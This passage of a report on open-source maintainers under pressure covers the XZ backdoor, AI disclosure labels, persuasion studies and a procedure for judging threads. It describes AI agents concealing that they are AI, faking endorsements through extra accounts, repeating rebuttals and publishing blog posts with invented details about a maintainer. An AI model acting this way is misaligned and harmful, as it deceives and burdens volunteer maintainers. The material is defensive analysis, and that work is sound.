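By mid-2022 Collin had worked with Jia Tan both on and off the mailing list, and he would presumably have vouched for him sincerely. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the public learned of the backdoor, Collin sent the Linux kernel developers a proposal that named himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the kernel's XZ code. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith. Vouching leads others to rely on a member's judgement even when it is mistaken, so a project should record who vouched for whom. If an account turns out to be false, members can then recheck everyone it vouched for.

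In the Fedora case, a member might well have already vouched for the account, and the agent would have inherited that vouch. Vouching would have helped later, because the member would probably have known how to reach the contributor outside the thread and could have suspended the vouch until he answered.

| Remedy | XZ Utils | Fedora | AISI test | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor labels | Would have marked the complainers as new, if used on the mailing list | A warning only if the account was new to Anaconda | Would have marked the pull request's author as new | Possible delay |
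| Pull requests only from people with access | Would have kept out Jia Tan's first patches, but not the complaints | Would have worked if the account had no access | Would have stopped the pull request | Almost no way to contribute code |
| Vouching by a member | Little use once Collin trusted Jia Tan | Would have helped in reaching the account holder | Would have stopped the pull request unless a member was deceived | They need a member's attention first |

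Vouching is hardest on people without contacts. Demir, for example, was trying to get experience because employers had turned him down, and a project that required an introduction would have shut him out too. Projects can make this easier on newcomers by letting strangers earn a vouch through a clear bug report or a small documentation fix. But agents can write bug reports too, so the maintainers would have to read those reports, which would take up some of the time they had hoped to save.

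A vouch should also cover a specific permission. Letting someone submit patches for review is much less risky than letting them merge code that nobody else has approved, as Jia Tan eventually could. Requiring a second person to approve every merge would have made the XZ attack harder, but perhaps not by much. In 2023 Collin reworked a change that later helped the backdoor function, and he saw nothing wrong with it. A project with one tired maintainer may need an experienced outside reviewer before it lets a newcomer merge code alone, even if the newcomer has a good record and many users are asking for it.

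## Whether a label changes how people respond to an agent

Suppose the fifth polite rebuttal on a pull request is labeled as written by an AI agent. The reviewer might then trust its claims less, feel less obliged to answer, or find it easier to close the thread and mute the account. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a reviewer might believe the whole rebuttal and still feel free to ignore it.

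Most experiments have measured trust and persuasion, although pressure on maintainers works largely by taking up their time and making them feel obligated. A plain AI label seems to do little to make a message less persuasive. Weaker evidence, mostly from a survey, suggests that reviewers feel they owe an agent less. There is hardly any evidence on whether a label makes refusing easier.

### AI labels and persuasion

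*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

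Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label did weaken the messages, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. Messages labelled as AI-written were about one point less persuasive than those labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Older participants, however, reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

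*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in conversations, which are more like review threads than single messages are. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy and hide that goal. Participants who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, and moved 6.3 points.

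The label may have failed there because participants already thought they were talking to an AI chatbot. Afterwards, 98% or 99% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had been. But that can't explain the earlier result from the study by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of the unlabelled group thought AI had written their message.

For a pull request, the equivalent of the third group's notice might be "This agent's instructions are to get the change merged and to answer every objection". Nobody seems to have tried this on maintainers. They already assume that whoever opens a pull request wants it merged, so the second instruction would be more useful to them. They would learn from it that giving another reason is unlikely to end the discussion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that such a notice can mislead because it depends on what the operator reports.

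*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI systems that flatter their users. A basic AI disclosure did not significantly change what people thought of the system. An explicit warning about flattery lowered trust slightly, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on whether people took the advice.

Other studies have found a clear bias against text labelled as AI-generated. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), raters favoured text labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written rather than human-written.

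These results can be reconciled, because asking people how persuasive a text is differs from measuring whether it changed their minds. The survey also cites a study in which revealing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but didn't change how highly people rated its advice or whether they intended to use it. A maintainer may therefore feel wary of a labelled agent and still be persuaded by its arguments about as much as if it had no label.

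*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This suggests that labels could matter more on GitHub than in most of these experiments, because maintainers see such a mix every day.

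### Identical code with and without a label

Experiments on code review mostly measure how reviewers rate the author's competence. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author 9% less competent.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, conducted at a large Chinese technology company. The penalty was 0.31 standard deviations overall, but 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI tools and 0.02 among those who had.

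Butler and colleagues then tested 447 engineers at Microsoft, nearly 98% of whom used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with commit messages that stated whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use lowered competence ratings by 0.07 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and their data rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. The same engineers rated code and authors lower when the author had a junior job title, so labels could influence their ratings even though the AI disclosure apparently did not.

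Some participants may have missed the disclosure, since the researchers did not directly check who noticed it. Both experiments also concern a person who used AI as a tool. There is less evidence on unattended agents, and it is older. Butler and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than those labelled as human-made. The study presented the machine as fully autonomous.

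Two early field tests had different results. *Among the Machines* (2016) describes a bot that answered programming questions on Stack Overflow, first posing as a human and later revealing that it was a machine. The two versions did the same job but "elicited quite different reactions", though other things may have changed between the two runs. In *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020), developers accepted most of the 14 pull requests from a bot that tidied code, and rejected none. They told the researchers that it generally made no difference whether a pull request came from a bot or a human. But that bot proposed small clean-ups to a team that had agreed to host it, which is very different from a stranger's agent contesting a rejection.

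### How agents' pull requests fare

GitHub records show what happened in real projects, but they can't isolate the effect of the label. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. The median time to merge was similar, at 1.23 hours for agents and 1.04 for people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a comparison, probably the same one, between Claude Code's pull requests and human ones from the same authors and projects. If it is the same, the authors' reputations can't explain the gap in merge rates, but differences in the tasks or the code still could.

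*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) locates the gap more precisely by comparing agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |

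Reviewers looked at agents' pull requests nearly as often as people's but approved them much less often. The last row mostly reflects permissions, because 88% of the unapproved human pull requests that were merged were merged by their authors. These figures imply that projects merged about 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. About 25 of those 80 percentage points come from people merging their own unapproved work, which reviewers' views of agents cannot explain. Comparing overall merge rates can therefore greatly exaggerate how much reviewers penalise agents.

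### Whether reviewers feel they owe an agent an answer

The best evidence on obligation comes from *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners with experience of code review. The researchers asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without requesting more explanation if it had passed its automated tests, first for human-written changes and then for AI-generated ones.

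| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the researchers treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. The gap is widest for restructuring code, where tests may not reveal a change in behaviour and the reviewer has to rely on the author's claim.

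Many respondents also wrote that they treat AI and human contributors differently. Of 195 usable answers about communication, 54 described a blunter or less instructive tone with AI-authored work. "I can be totally blunt," one reviewer wrote. In another question, 73 of 128 usable answers said in some form that reviewers invest more when they can see that the contributor has. This helps explain how polite pressure might weaken once the reviewer knows the contributor is an agent. A label removes the impression that a long, careful rebuttal took somebody an evening to write and so deserves a considered reply.

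Maintainers' actual comments are consistent with this. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands steering an agent, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests in the same projects. A reviewer doesn't need to thank an agent or justify an instruction to it. But many of these comments presumably came from people directing agents they had chosen to use, and someone else's agent may not obey a reviewer's commands.

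Community norms can also allow maintainers not to answer. Scientific Python tells contributors that "Maintainers should never have to argue with a bot", and asks anyone whose replies come from an AI to say so. Under that norm, a maintainer has a reason to stop replying when a rebuttal is labelled as AI-written, even if its argument is good.

None of this measures how often people mute, block or refuse an agent because of a label. The closest figures again come from what reviewers told Rahman, Alam and colleagues. About 13% said they now review AI-authored pull requests last. Asked about newcomers who seemed to be submitting AI-generated work and moving on, 12.6% of respondents chose to close submissions that looked like unmodified AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding, a request that an agent could answer and so keep the thread going.

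People who know about an attempt to persuade them don't necessarily leave the conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 compared with 3.0) and argued back more. The first two rounds were compulsory, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have ignored the chatbot entirely. But a maintainer who reacted the same way would protect their judgement and spend more time on the exchange.

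### What disclosure costs an honest operator

If reviewers treat labelled agents worse, operators who disclose their agents are at a disadvantage to those who conceal them. People who disclose ordinary AI assistance may also be judged more harshly. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports an experiment in which 1,215 participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who had help from a colleague. Butler and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who didn't, and less than autonomous agents doing the same task.

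The more disclosure lowers the chance of a merge, the better detection has to be to make disclosure the better choice. As with a ban, concealment succeeds with probability *m*(1 − *d*), where *m* is the chance of a merge for a patch that passes as a person's and *d* is the chance of being caught. If *a* is the chance of a merge after disclosure, disclosure is the better choice when *d* is greater than 1 − *a*/*m*.

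The detection rate only has to exceed 8% with the overall merge rates of 83.8% and 91.0%, but it would have to exceed 62% with the survey's figures for restructuring code. Both thresholds are rough, because the merge rates compare different pull requests and the survey asked about accepting a change without further explanation, not about eventually merging it. Still, they suggest that honesty could reduce the chance of acceptance only slightly for routine fixes, but much more for the changes where a reviewer most wants to know who wrote the code.

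The calculation also leaves out reputation, which discourages established contributors from hiding that they use an agent more than it discourages operators with disposable accounts. Any penalty for labeling an agent therefore falls mainly on operators who were already behaving well.

### Rewards for agents that identify themselves

One proposed remedy is to give disclosed agents a faster review. In March 2026 the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools for AI systems, wrote in its contribution guide that automated agents could get their pull requests "fast-tracked" by adding three robot emoji to the title. According to Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), 21 of the 40 new pull requests in the first 24 hours carried the emoji, and the maintainer estimated that agents had written another eight without them. By that estimate, nearly three-quarters of the agents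 identified themselves.

The fast lane was a trick. The maintainer took submissions without the emoji to be from people and put those first. The episode shows that many agents will disclose that they are agents when a project's instructions ask them to and offer a reward. It doesn't show that a real fast lane works, and a false one probably won't work for long, because operators who learn of it can tell their agents to ignore it.

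It isn't clear that the reward mattered. In a discussion of a Godot proposal by StarryWorm (2026), a member of the project asked whether a deceptive offer works better than an explicit requirement to disclose, and suspected that a well-meaning agent would comply with either. Glama's maintainer can't tell, because every agent that read the guide saw the same promise. If agents just follow the instructions they read, the operator's incentives matter less than the calculation above assumes, at least until the operator overrides those instructions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that projects with AI policies tend to see more disclosure, though these projects may also differ in other ways.

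Giving labelled agents faster reviews would also use up reviewers' attention, which is scarce. Projects might find it easier to promise these agents a prompt decision, even if the answer is often no. Operators would at least learn quickly where their agents are unwelcome.

Projects can also reduce the penalty by asking every contributor for the same evidence. When Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked what makes a newcomer's AI-authored pull request credible, 82.4% of respondents gave high weight to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. If a project requires a failing test and a passing one from everyone, contributors have no reason to hide an agent to avoid the requirement. But a persistent agent produces professional replies most easily, so test results deserve more weight than professional replies.

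A visible label can help an agent over time. *Merged, Not Measured* found that where agents such as Copilot, Devin and Jules work under their own bot accounts, acceptance rises with the agent's track record in that repository. An agent that hides behind a series of new accounts can't build that record. Only agents that stay with a project and do good work there benefit, so the label offers little to an operator who wants one patch merged quickly.

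## Which behaviours count as pressure once the actor is known

A weekly reminder from a person is hard to ignore because somebody is waiting for an answer. If a labelled agent sends the same weekly reminder, the maintainer can mute it without offending anyone. Refusing is therefore less uncomfortable, which makes the agent's reminder less like pressure.

This is consistent with defining pressure by conduct, because the same conduct can make refusal more or less costly depending on who is acting.

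### Six behaviours and four actors

The table gives a judgement on one example of each of six behaviours. A disclosed agent says in its profile or messages that it is an agent, while a concealed agent lets people take it for a person. In the row on endorsements, the actor is whoever runs the supporting accounts.

| Behaviour | Human | Disclosed agent, known operator | Disclosed agent, unknown operator | Concealed agent |
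|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third rebuttal with no new evidence | Borderline | Borderline | Pressure | Pressure |
| Weekly reminders for a month | Borderline | Acceptable | Acceptable | Pressure |
| A complaint of unfair treatment that cites a similar merged patch | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Borderline |
| Two endorsements from other accounts | Acceptable | Acceptable | Borderline | Pressure |
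| A long list of the maintainer's past decisions, compiled to show hypocrisy | Borderline | Borderline | Pressure | Pressure |
| A blog post that names the maintainer and criticises the decision | Borderline | Borderline | Pressure | Pressure |

Another maintainer could reasonably move some of these verdicts a step up or down. The verdicts also apply only to projects that let agents take part, and many don't. Hora and colleagues quote the rule of attrs, a Python library: "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw". (OpenClaw is a popular program for running agents.) On a project with this rule, even a polite reply from an unsupervised agent is a violation.

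A maintainer can use the last column only after learning that the contributor is an agent. Until then, the account looks like a person's, and the maintainer will judge it by the first column. This is tolerable for most rows, because a borderline verdict is enough to justify asking the contributor to stop. The exception is endorsements, which a maintainer using the first column would accept even though they may be fake.

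### Rebuttals and the time they take

Suppose a contributor replies six times after a rejection, and each reply takes the maintainer 12 minutes to read and check. A person might spend 20 minutes writing each one. The operator of an unattended agent spends almost no time, though they may pay for the model.

| | A person writes the replies | An unattended agent writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's time, one project | 120 minutes | Almost none |
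| Maintainer's time, one project | 72 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Sender's time, 50 projects | 100 hours | Almost none |
| Maintainers' time, 50 projects | 60 hours | 60 hours |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the sender's effort matters. A person loses more time than the maintainer does, which is a good reason to stop, and few people would spend 100 hours arguing with 50 projects. An agent could argue with all 50 at once. Each maintainer would see only six replies, and perhaps nobody outside the platform would notice the 60 hours that the maintainers lost in total.

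A maintainer might also reasonably take another look at a patch that someone has spent two hours defending, because that person probably believes in it. Six replies from an agent don't give the maintainer the same reason, since they show only that nobody has told the agent to stop.

The argument applies to any reply that takes little effort to send, including some that people send. A person who takes two minutes to paste in each of six chatbot replies spends 12 minutes, a sixth of the time the maintainer loses. So a label that identifies a contributor as an AI agent is an imperfect guide to effort, although an unattended agent is the clearest case of low effort.

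Fifty is a realistic number of projects for one agent to approach. Kai Gritun, the agent that emailed PouchDB's maintainer, approached 95 projects in February 2026 from an account created on the first of that month, according to Kikar HaShabbat. If it had argued with the maintainers of each project for 72 minutes, they would have lost 114 hours in total. But nothing suggests that it argued for that long, and 22 of the projects accepted changes from it, so some of the time spent on review was presumably worthwhile.

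An operator can also check an agent's findings instead of leaving that work to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If there were only 2,000 raw findings and each took 12 minutes to read, maintainers would have spent 400 hours reading them all, compared with about 20 hours for the 99 reports.

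Polite comments can also burden maintainers. Fatima, Nawaz and Abrar (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 comments that reviewer bots left on 4,532 pull requests from agents. The comments were civil, but pull requests with more bot activity took longer to resolve, and the feedback on them was less relevant on average. Difficult pull requests may attract more comments, so this doesn't prove the bots caused the delay.

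Few projects limit how much of a reviewer's time one contributor can use. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, scored six organisations' AI policies from 0 to 5 on protecting maintainers from excessive work. Three scored 0 and none scored above 2, because a 3 required a mandatory provision. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, comes fairly close by telling contributors to be confident that a review is "a good use of scarce maintainer time".

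A person's third reworded rebuttal is borderline, because they may have misunderstood the answer and are also spending their own time and effort on the exchange. A disclosed agent spends neither, which makes its repetition worse, but the maintainer can ignore it more comfortably and can ask a known operator to stop it. These differences roughly cancel out, so the agent's third rebuttal is also borderline until the operator has received that request. After that, further repetition is pressure.

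If nobody knows who operates an agent, the maintainer has no one to ask, and the agent may keep replying indefinitely. An agent that hides that it is an AI also misleads the maintainer into thinking a person is putting in the effort, so the maintainer may spend time on a considerate answer that no person will read.

### Reminders and complaints of unfair treatment

Reminders are the clearest case of disclosure making conduct more acceptable. A person who politely writes every week for a month may still make the maintainer feel guilty. A disclosed agent's reminders are more like calendar alerts, which the maintainer can mute whether or not the operator is known. Both columns for disclosed agents therefore have the same verdict.

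That verdict holds only if muting works. If the maintainer mutes a thread and the agent then opens another or mentions them elsewhere, it is again making it harder to refuse, and its reminders become pressure. When an agent is passed off as a person, its reminders are pressure from the start, because they rely on the maintainer's sense of obligation to someone who doesn't exist.

The actor matters least when the complaint is a specific one about unfair treatment. Suppose a contributor writes, "You closed my patch for adding a dependency, but last week you merged another patch that adds the same dependency." The maintainer can check this in a minute or two. If it is true, the project has been inconsistent and should explain or correct the decision, even if the complaint came from an agent with no known operator.

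When a concealed AI agent complains by comparing its patch with another, the complaint is borderline because it may include a personal claim the maintainer can't check, such as "I'm a student and this was my first contribution". The comparison still deserves an answer, but the personal appeal is pressure because it makes refusal seem unkind to someone who doesn't exist.

A vague complaint is worse than a specific one, whoever makes it. MJ Rathbun's comment on matplotlib, as SoylentNews reproduces it, said "Judge the code, not the coder" and alleged prejudice. Such an accusation makes refusal look shameful without giving the maintainer another decision to compare with the refusal.

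### What two endorsements are worth

Suppose a maintainer thinks a patch has an even chance of being sound. Two other accounts then report that they tested it and it works. Assume an independent tester is three times as likely to endorse a sound patch as an unsound one.

The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that the patch is sound with the chance that it isn't. Here they start even, at 1 to 1. Each independent endorsement triples them, so two endorsements raise them to 9 to 1, a 90% chance that the patch is sound.

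If one person controls both accounts, the second endorsement adds no evidence, because that person could post it without testing the patch again. The odds that the patch is sound are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the same person also wrote the patch, they would presumably endorse it whether or not it was sound, so the maintainer's estimate returns to what it was before either endorsement.

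| Who controls the two supporting accounts | Odds that the patch is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent people | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One person, not the patch's author | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The patch's author | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A maintainer who wrongly treats the author's two accounts as independent users will be 90% confident when they should be at 50%.

Maintainers usually can't tell which row applies, and even a small chance of fake support makes a large difference. Suppose there are 1,000 sound patches and 1,000 unsound ones, and 10% of the authors in each group invent two endorsements, producing 100 fake pairs per group. For the other 900 patches in each group, two real users each independently endorse a sound patch 30% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. On average, both will endorse 81 of the sound patches and nine of the unsound ones.

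The maintainer now sees two endorsements on 181 sound patches and 109 unsound ones, so a patch with two endorsements has a 62% chance of being sound, far below 90%. Fake support makes endorsements so much less reliable here because real users rarely comment, while an author with spare accounts always can.

The 50% figure assumes that authors of sound and unsound patches are equally likely to cheat. Authors of unsound patches seem likely to cheat more often, so 50% may be too high once a maintainer discovers that an author faked two supporters.

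Disclosure solves much of the problem. If an operator writes "my other agent also tested this", the maintainer can treat the test as part of the author's own work. The endorsement is acceptable because the operator hasn't invented other supporters, but it shouldn't count as outside support. If two agents are labelled but their operators are unknown, the maintainer can't tell whether they belong to the same person, so the case is borderline. If a concealed agent runs the accounts, as in AISI's test, it invents people who seem to expect agreement.

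Two agents with different operators can still make the same mistakes. If both run on the same model and it overlooks a certain kind of bug, both may approve a patch that contains it. With the numbers above, their combined endorsements would be worth between 75% and 90%.

A person can do all of this without automation. Someone who secretly runs two supporting accounts is doing the same thing as the concealed agent and should be judged the same way. The "acceptable" in the table's first column applies only to people who really are independent.

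### Research into a maintainer's past and public criticism

Looking up a maintainer's earlier decisions is often useful. If a contributor finds that the maintainer rejected the same idea five years ago and explains what has changed, that saves everyone time. But compiling a long list of past decisions to show hypocrisy shifts the argument from the patch to the maintainer's character. When a human does this, it is a borderline case of pressure, since the list may include a relevant precedent.

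An agent can compile such a list within minutes for every maintainer who refuses it. The agent can also get things wrong. Shambaugh writes that the post about him presented invented details as fact. A known operator can check the list, correct it and take it down, so the verdict stays at borderline. If the operator is unknown, the maintainer must spend time disproving the claims or leave them standing, which makes it harder to refuse.

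If an agent conceals that it is an AI, its list may also frighten the maintainer, who would reasonably believe that a stranger had spent days studying them and might wonder what that person would do next. Searching for personal information to use in the dispute is pressure no matter who does it.

Public criticism can be legitimate even if the maintainer dislikes it. A blog post that explains why a decision will hurt users gives readers reasons they can assess. The post also puts the maintainer's reputation at risk if they refuse, particularly if it names a volunteer, so the table lists it as borderline. A person who publishes under their own name or a long-standing pseudonym risks their reputation too, and the maintainer can ask them for a correction. The same is true of an operator who takes responsibility for an agent's post.

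An agent with no known operator risks very little and could publish a similar post after every rejection. If it poses as a person, readers may also believe that the project has mistreated a real user. Both cases are pressure, but a reader should still consider whether the criticism is right, since a claim about a bug can be true whoever publishes it.

### GitHub's conduct rules and the 2024 warning signs

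GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies, which apply to everyone on the platform, cover some of these behaviours. They ban harassment, posting someone's personal information without consent, and fraudulently misrepresenting one's identity. They also ban "coordinated inauthentic activity", such as fake accounts and automated inauthentic activity.

GitHub's separate policy on bullying and harassment lists conduct such as targeted personal attacks, piling on, and following a user around the platform in an intimidating way. It also covers taking part in a conversation "disingenuously" in a way that undermines sincere discussion. But disagreement "may not rise to the level of harassment", and criticism of projects doesn't necessarily break the policy.

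The warning signs come from *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024), published on 15 April 2024, soon after the discovery of the XZ backdoor. The alert, by the leaders of the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation, describes another apparent takeover attempt. OpenJS, which supports JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names, with overlapping GitHub-associated email addresses. The senders demanded an urgent update to a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, gave no details, and wanted OpenJS to make them maintainers. OpenJS gave none of them privileged access.

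The alert lists eight warning signs. Four concern the code or how the project builds it, such as files that people can't read. The other four are friendly but aggressive persistence by little-known people, strangers' requests to become maintainers, endorsements from other unknown accounts, and false urgency. The alert also advises maintainers to notice messages that make them doubt themselves or feel they aren't doing enough.

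| Behaviour | GitHub's rules | The 2024 alert |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rebuttals | Banned if they significantly or continually disrupt others | Persistent pursuit by little-known people |
| Reminders | Banned if they cause excessive notifications | False urgency |
| Complaints of unfair treatment | Generally allowed, unless disingenuous | Messages that cause self-doubt |
| Endorsements | Banned if they come from fake accounts | Support from unknown accounts |
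| Research into a maintainer's past | Banned if it exposes personal information or involves intimidating pursuit | No specific warning |
| Public criticism | Generally allowed, but not targeted personal attacks | Messages that cause feelings of inadequacy |

GitHub's rules fit fake endorsements well but are hard to apply to polite rebuttals. A sixth courteous reply about the patch isn't off-topic, meaningless or insulting. GitHub could still treat it as continual disruption, but six replies in one thread may not seem excessive. It would have a much better case if it counted the account's replies across all 50 projects.

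The warning signs depend more than GitHub's rules do on how familiar the contributor is. A newcomer who cares about a bug, writes several friendly messages and brings along two colleagues could match two of the four signs about people. Matching them is therefore a reason to check but doesn't prove an attack.

Friendly persistence has probably become a less informative warning sign since 2024. It used to take effort, so it suggested that somebody badly wanted something. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the XZ attack, points out that language models reduce this effort for attackers. They also make harmless persistence easier. An ordinary agent told to get its patch merged may be friendly and persistent by default, and a maintainer who investigated each one as a takeover attempt would soon run out of time.

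### A procedure for judging a thread

The procedure below combines GitHub's rules, the 2024 warning signs and the calculations above. No published study has tested whether it improves maintainers' decisions.

1. Judge the conduct. Assess any new evidence on its merits, whoever sent it, and act at once on threats, personal attacks or the release of private information.
2. If the verdict is still open, identify the actor. Look for a label, a statement in the profile and a way to reach an operator. If the signs conflict, treat the contributor as a person.
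3. If other accounts' support would affect the decision, look for links between them. Count accounts that appear to share a controller as one, and give no weight to those the author appears to control.
4. Choose the mildest response that is likely to end the cost.

The assessment starts with conduct because the maintainer can see it and it is enough to settle many cases. Mistakes about identity also do the least harm at this step. In the earlier example with 50 agent-run threads in 1,000, about half of a detector's flags were wrong. A maintainer who started by identifying the actor would carry those errors into every later judgement.

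When maintainers start with conduct, they also give the contributor a specific fault to correct, which is missing from the closures that Raskin and colleagues classify as "Looks AI to me".

A maintainer checks for links between accounts after identifying the actor, because links take longer to investigate and a known operator may say which accounts are theirs. The maintainer can skip this check if the patch comes with a conclusive test.

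Suppose an account submits a patch to stop a program from crashing on empty files. The maintainer rejects it because it breaks the program on Windows. The account replies three times that the crash is serious, and two other accounts write "works for me".

None of these messages addresses Windows, so the conduct is already borderline. The profile identifies the account as an agent and gives its operator's address. The maintainer writes to the operator, who confirms that all three accounts are theirs. The maintainer therefore disregards the endorsements and asks the operator to stop the replies until the patch passes a test on Windows. If the operator agrees, the maintainer doesn't need to block anyone. If the agent later returns with a passing test, the maintainer should read it.

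If the answer were different, the maintainer would need to handle the same thread differently. If the two supporters turned out to be real users, their comments would still contain no information about Windows, but the maintainer would know that the crash affects people. If the operator ignored the request and the replies continued, blocking the account would be fair.

GitHub provides several of the tools for the last step, and encourages maintainers to lock conversations or block users when necessary. GitHub's *Organizations can now block abusive users* explains that a blocked user can't open or comment on issues or pull requests in an organisation's public repositories, and that the organisation's audit log records the blocked activity. An operator who returns with a new account specifically to avoid the block breaks the harassment policy.

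A block stops one account in one organisation, but a report to GitHub can have wider effects. GitHub's *Notifications triggered by spam accounts are now correctly hidden* (2025) says that once GitHub flags an account as spam, users no longer see notifications from it, including past mentions. That would help all 50 maintainers in the cost example, but it is a severe response to an account that may only have been tiresome in one thread.

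Restricting who may open pull requests or issues is more drastic still. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that such limits reduce the volume of bad submissions but do not solve the problem of trust, since trusted accounts have also published malicious releases. A project worried about one suspicious supporter should look into that supporter instead of limiting who can contribute.

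### Whether effects alone should decide

A maintainer who has lost 72 minutes to the six replies may not care who wrote them. One could argue that pressure should be defined only by its effects on the maintainer, and that trying to identify the actor wastes more time.

GitHub's policy on disrupting other users largely takes this approach. Its examples include off-topic comments, empty pull requests and excessive notifications, and it doesn't distinguish between people and agents. A project could do the same by limiting everyone to two replies after a rejection unless they bring new evidence. In the 50-project example, this would reduce the time maintainers lose from 60 hours to 20. The project wouldn't need to detect agents, and nobody would have to prove that they were human.

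That is a strong argument for holding people and agents to the same limits on repetition. It also explains why a threat is unacceptable from anyone, and why a concealed agent shouldn't get extra chances just because the maintainer thinks it is a person.

But maintainers who judge conduct only by its effects can mistake good conduct for pressure. A correct report of a serious security flaw might take up a maintainer's weekend and embarrass them in public. Sinan Can Demir's warning in the AISI case made more work for myNetwork's maintainer, while the fake reviewer offered a reason to do less. A rule based only on time and discomfort would therefore favour the fake reviewer over Demir. Maintainers also have to consider what a message contributes.

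Fake endorsements are the harder problem for the objection because they may have no unpleasant effect. A maintainer who reads two of them may feel reassured and merge the patch. The harm is that the maintainer is 90% confident when the evidence supports only 50%, and can't discover the error without learning who controls the accounts.

Who is acting also affects what will happen next. Two accounts may each have taken 72 minutes of a maintainer's time. If one belongs to a person who will stop when asked, a polite request is enough, but the maintainer may need to block the other if it belongs to an agent whose operator never reads the thread. A project can limit repetition without knowing who is acting, but it needs facts about the actor to weigh endorsements and choose a suitable response.

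### Detectors that use actor data

Researchers have published detectors that use account and contribution records, but none has been shown to detect pressure on maintainers. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) comes closest to a tested warning system for attacks like the one on XZ. Nealon collected contribution records from XZ and 19 other projects and searched them for two patterns.

One search looked for fairly new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without anyone else's review. Out of 1,996 pull request authors, it selected the XZ attacker and three others, none of whom turned out to be an attacker. The other search looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being present for less than 20% of its history. It also selected four people, including the XZ attacker. Together, the two searches selected the attacker and five innocent contributors.

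That list is short enough to check by hand. But Nealon chose the patterns from accounts of the XZ attack and adjusted the filters after seeing the results, so the test can't show how well those patterns and filters would find a different attacker. The warning would also have come too late to help with the pressure, because Jia Tan first merged their own pull request in December 2022, about six months after Collin had described them as practically a co-maintainer. Nealon leaves detecting unusual pressure in mailing lists and issue trackers to future work.

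*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the procedure above. It suggests combining the tone of an account's messages, its support for a particular contributor and its lack of other activity in the project. An account that scolds the maintainer, praises one newcomer and never contributes anything would then stand out, even if no single message did.

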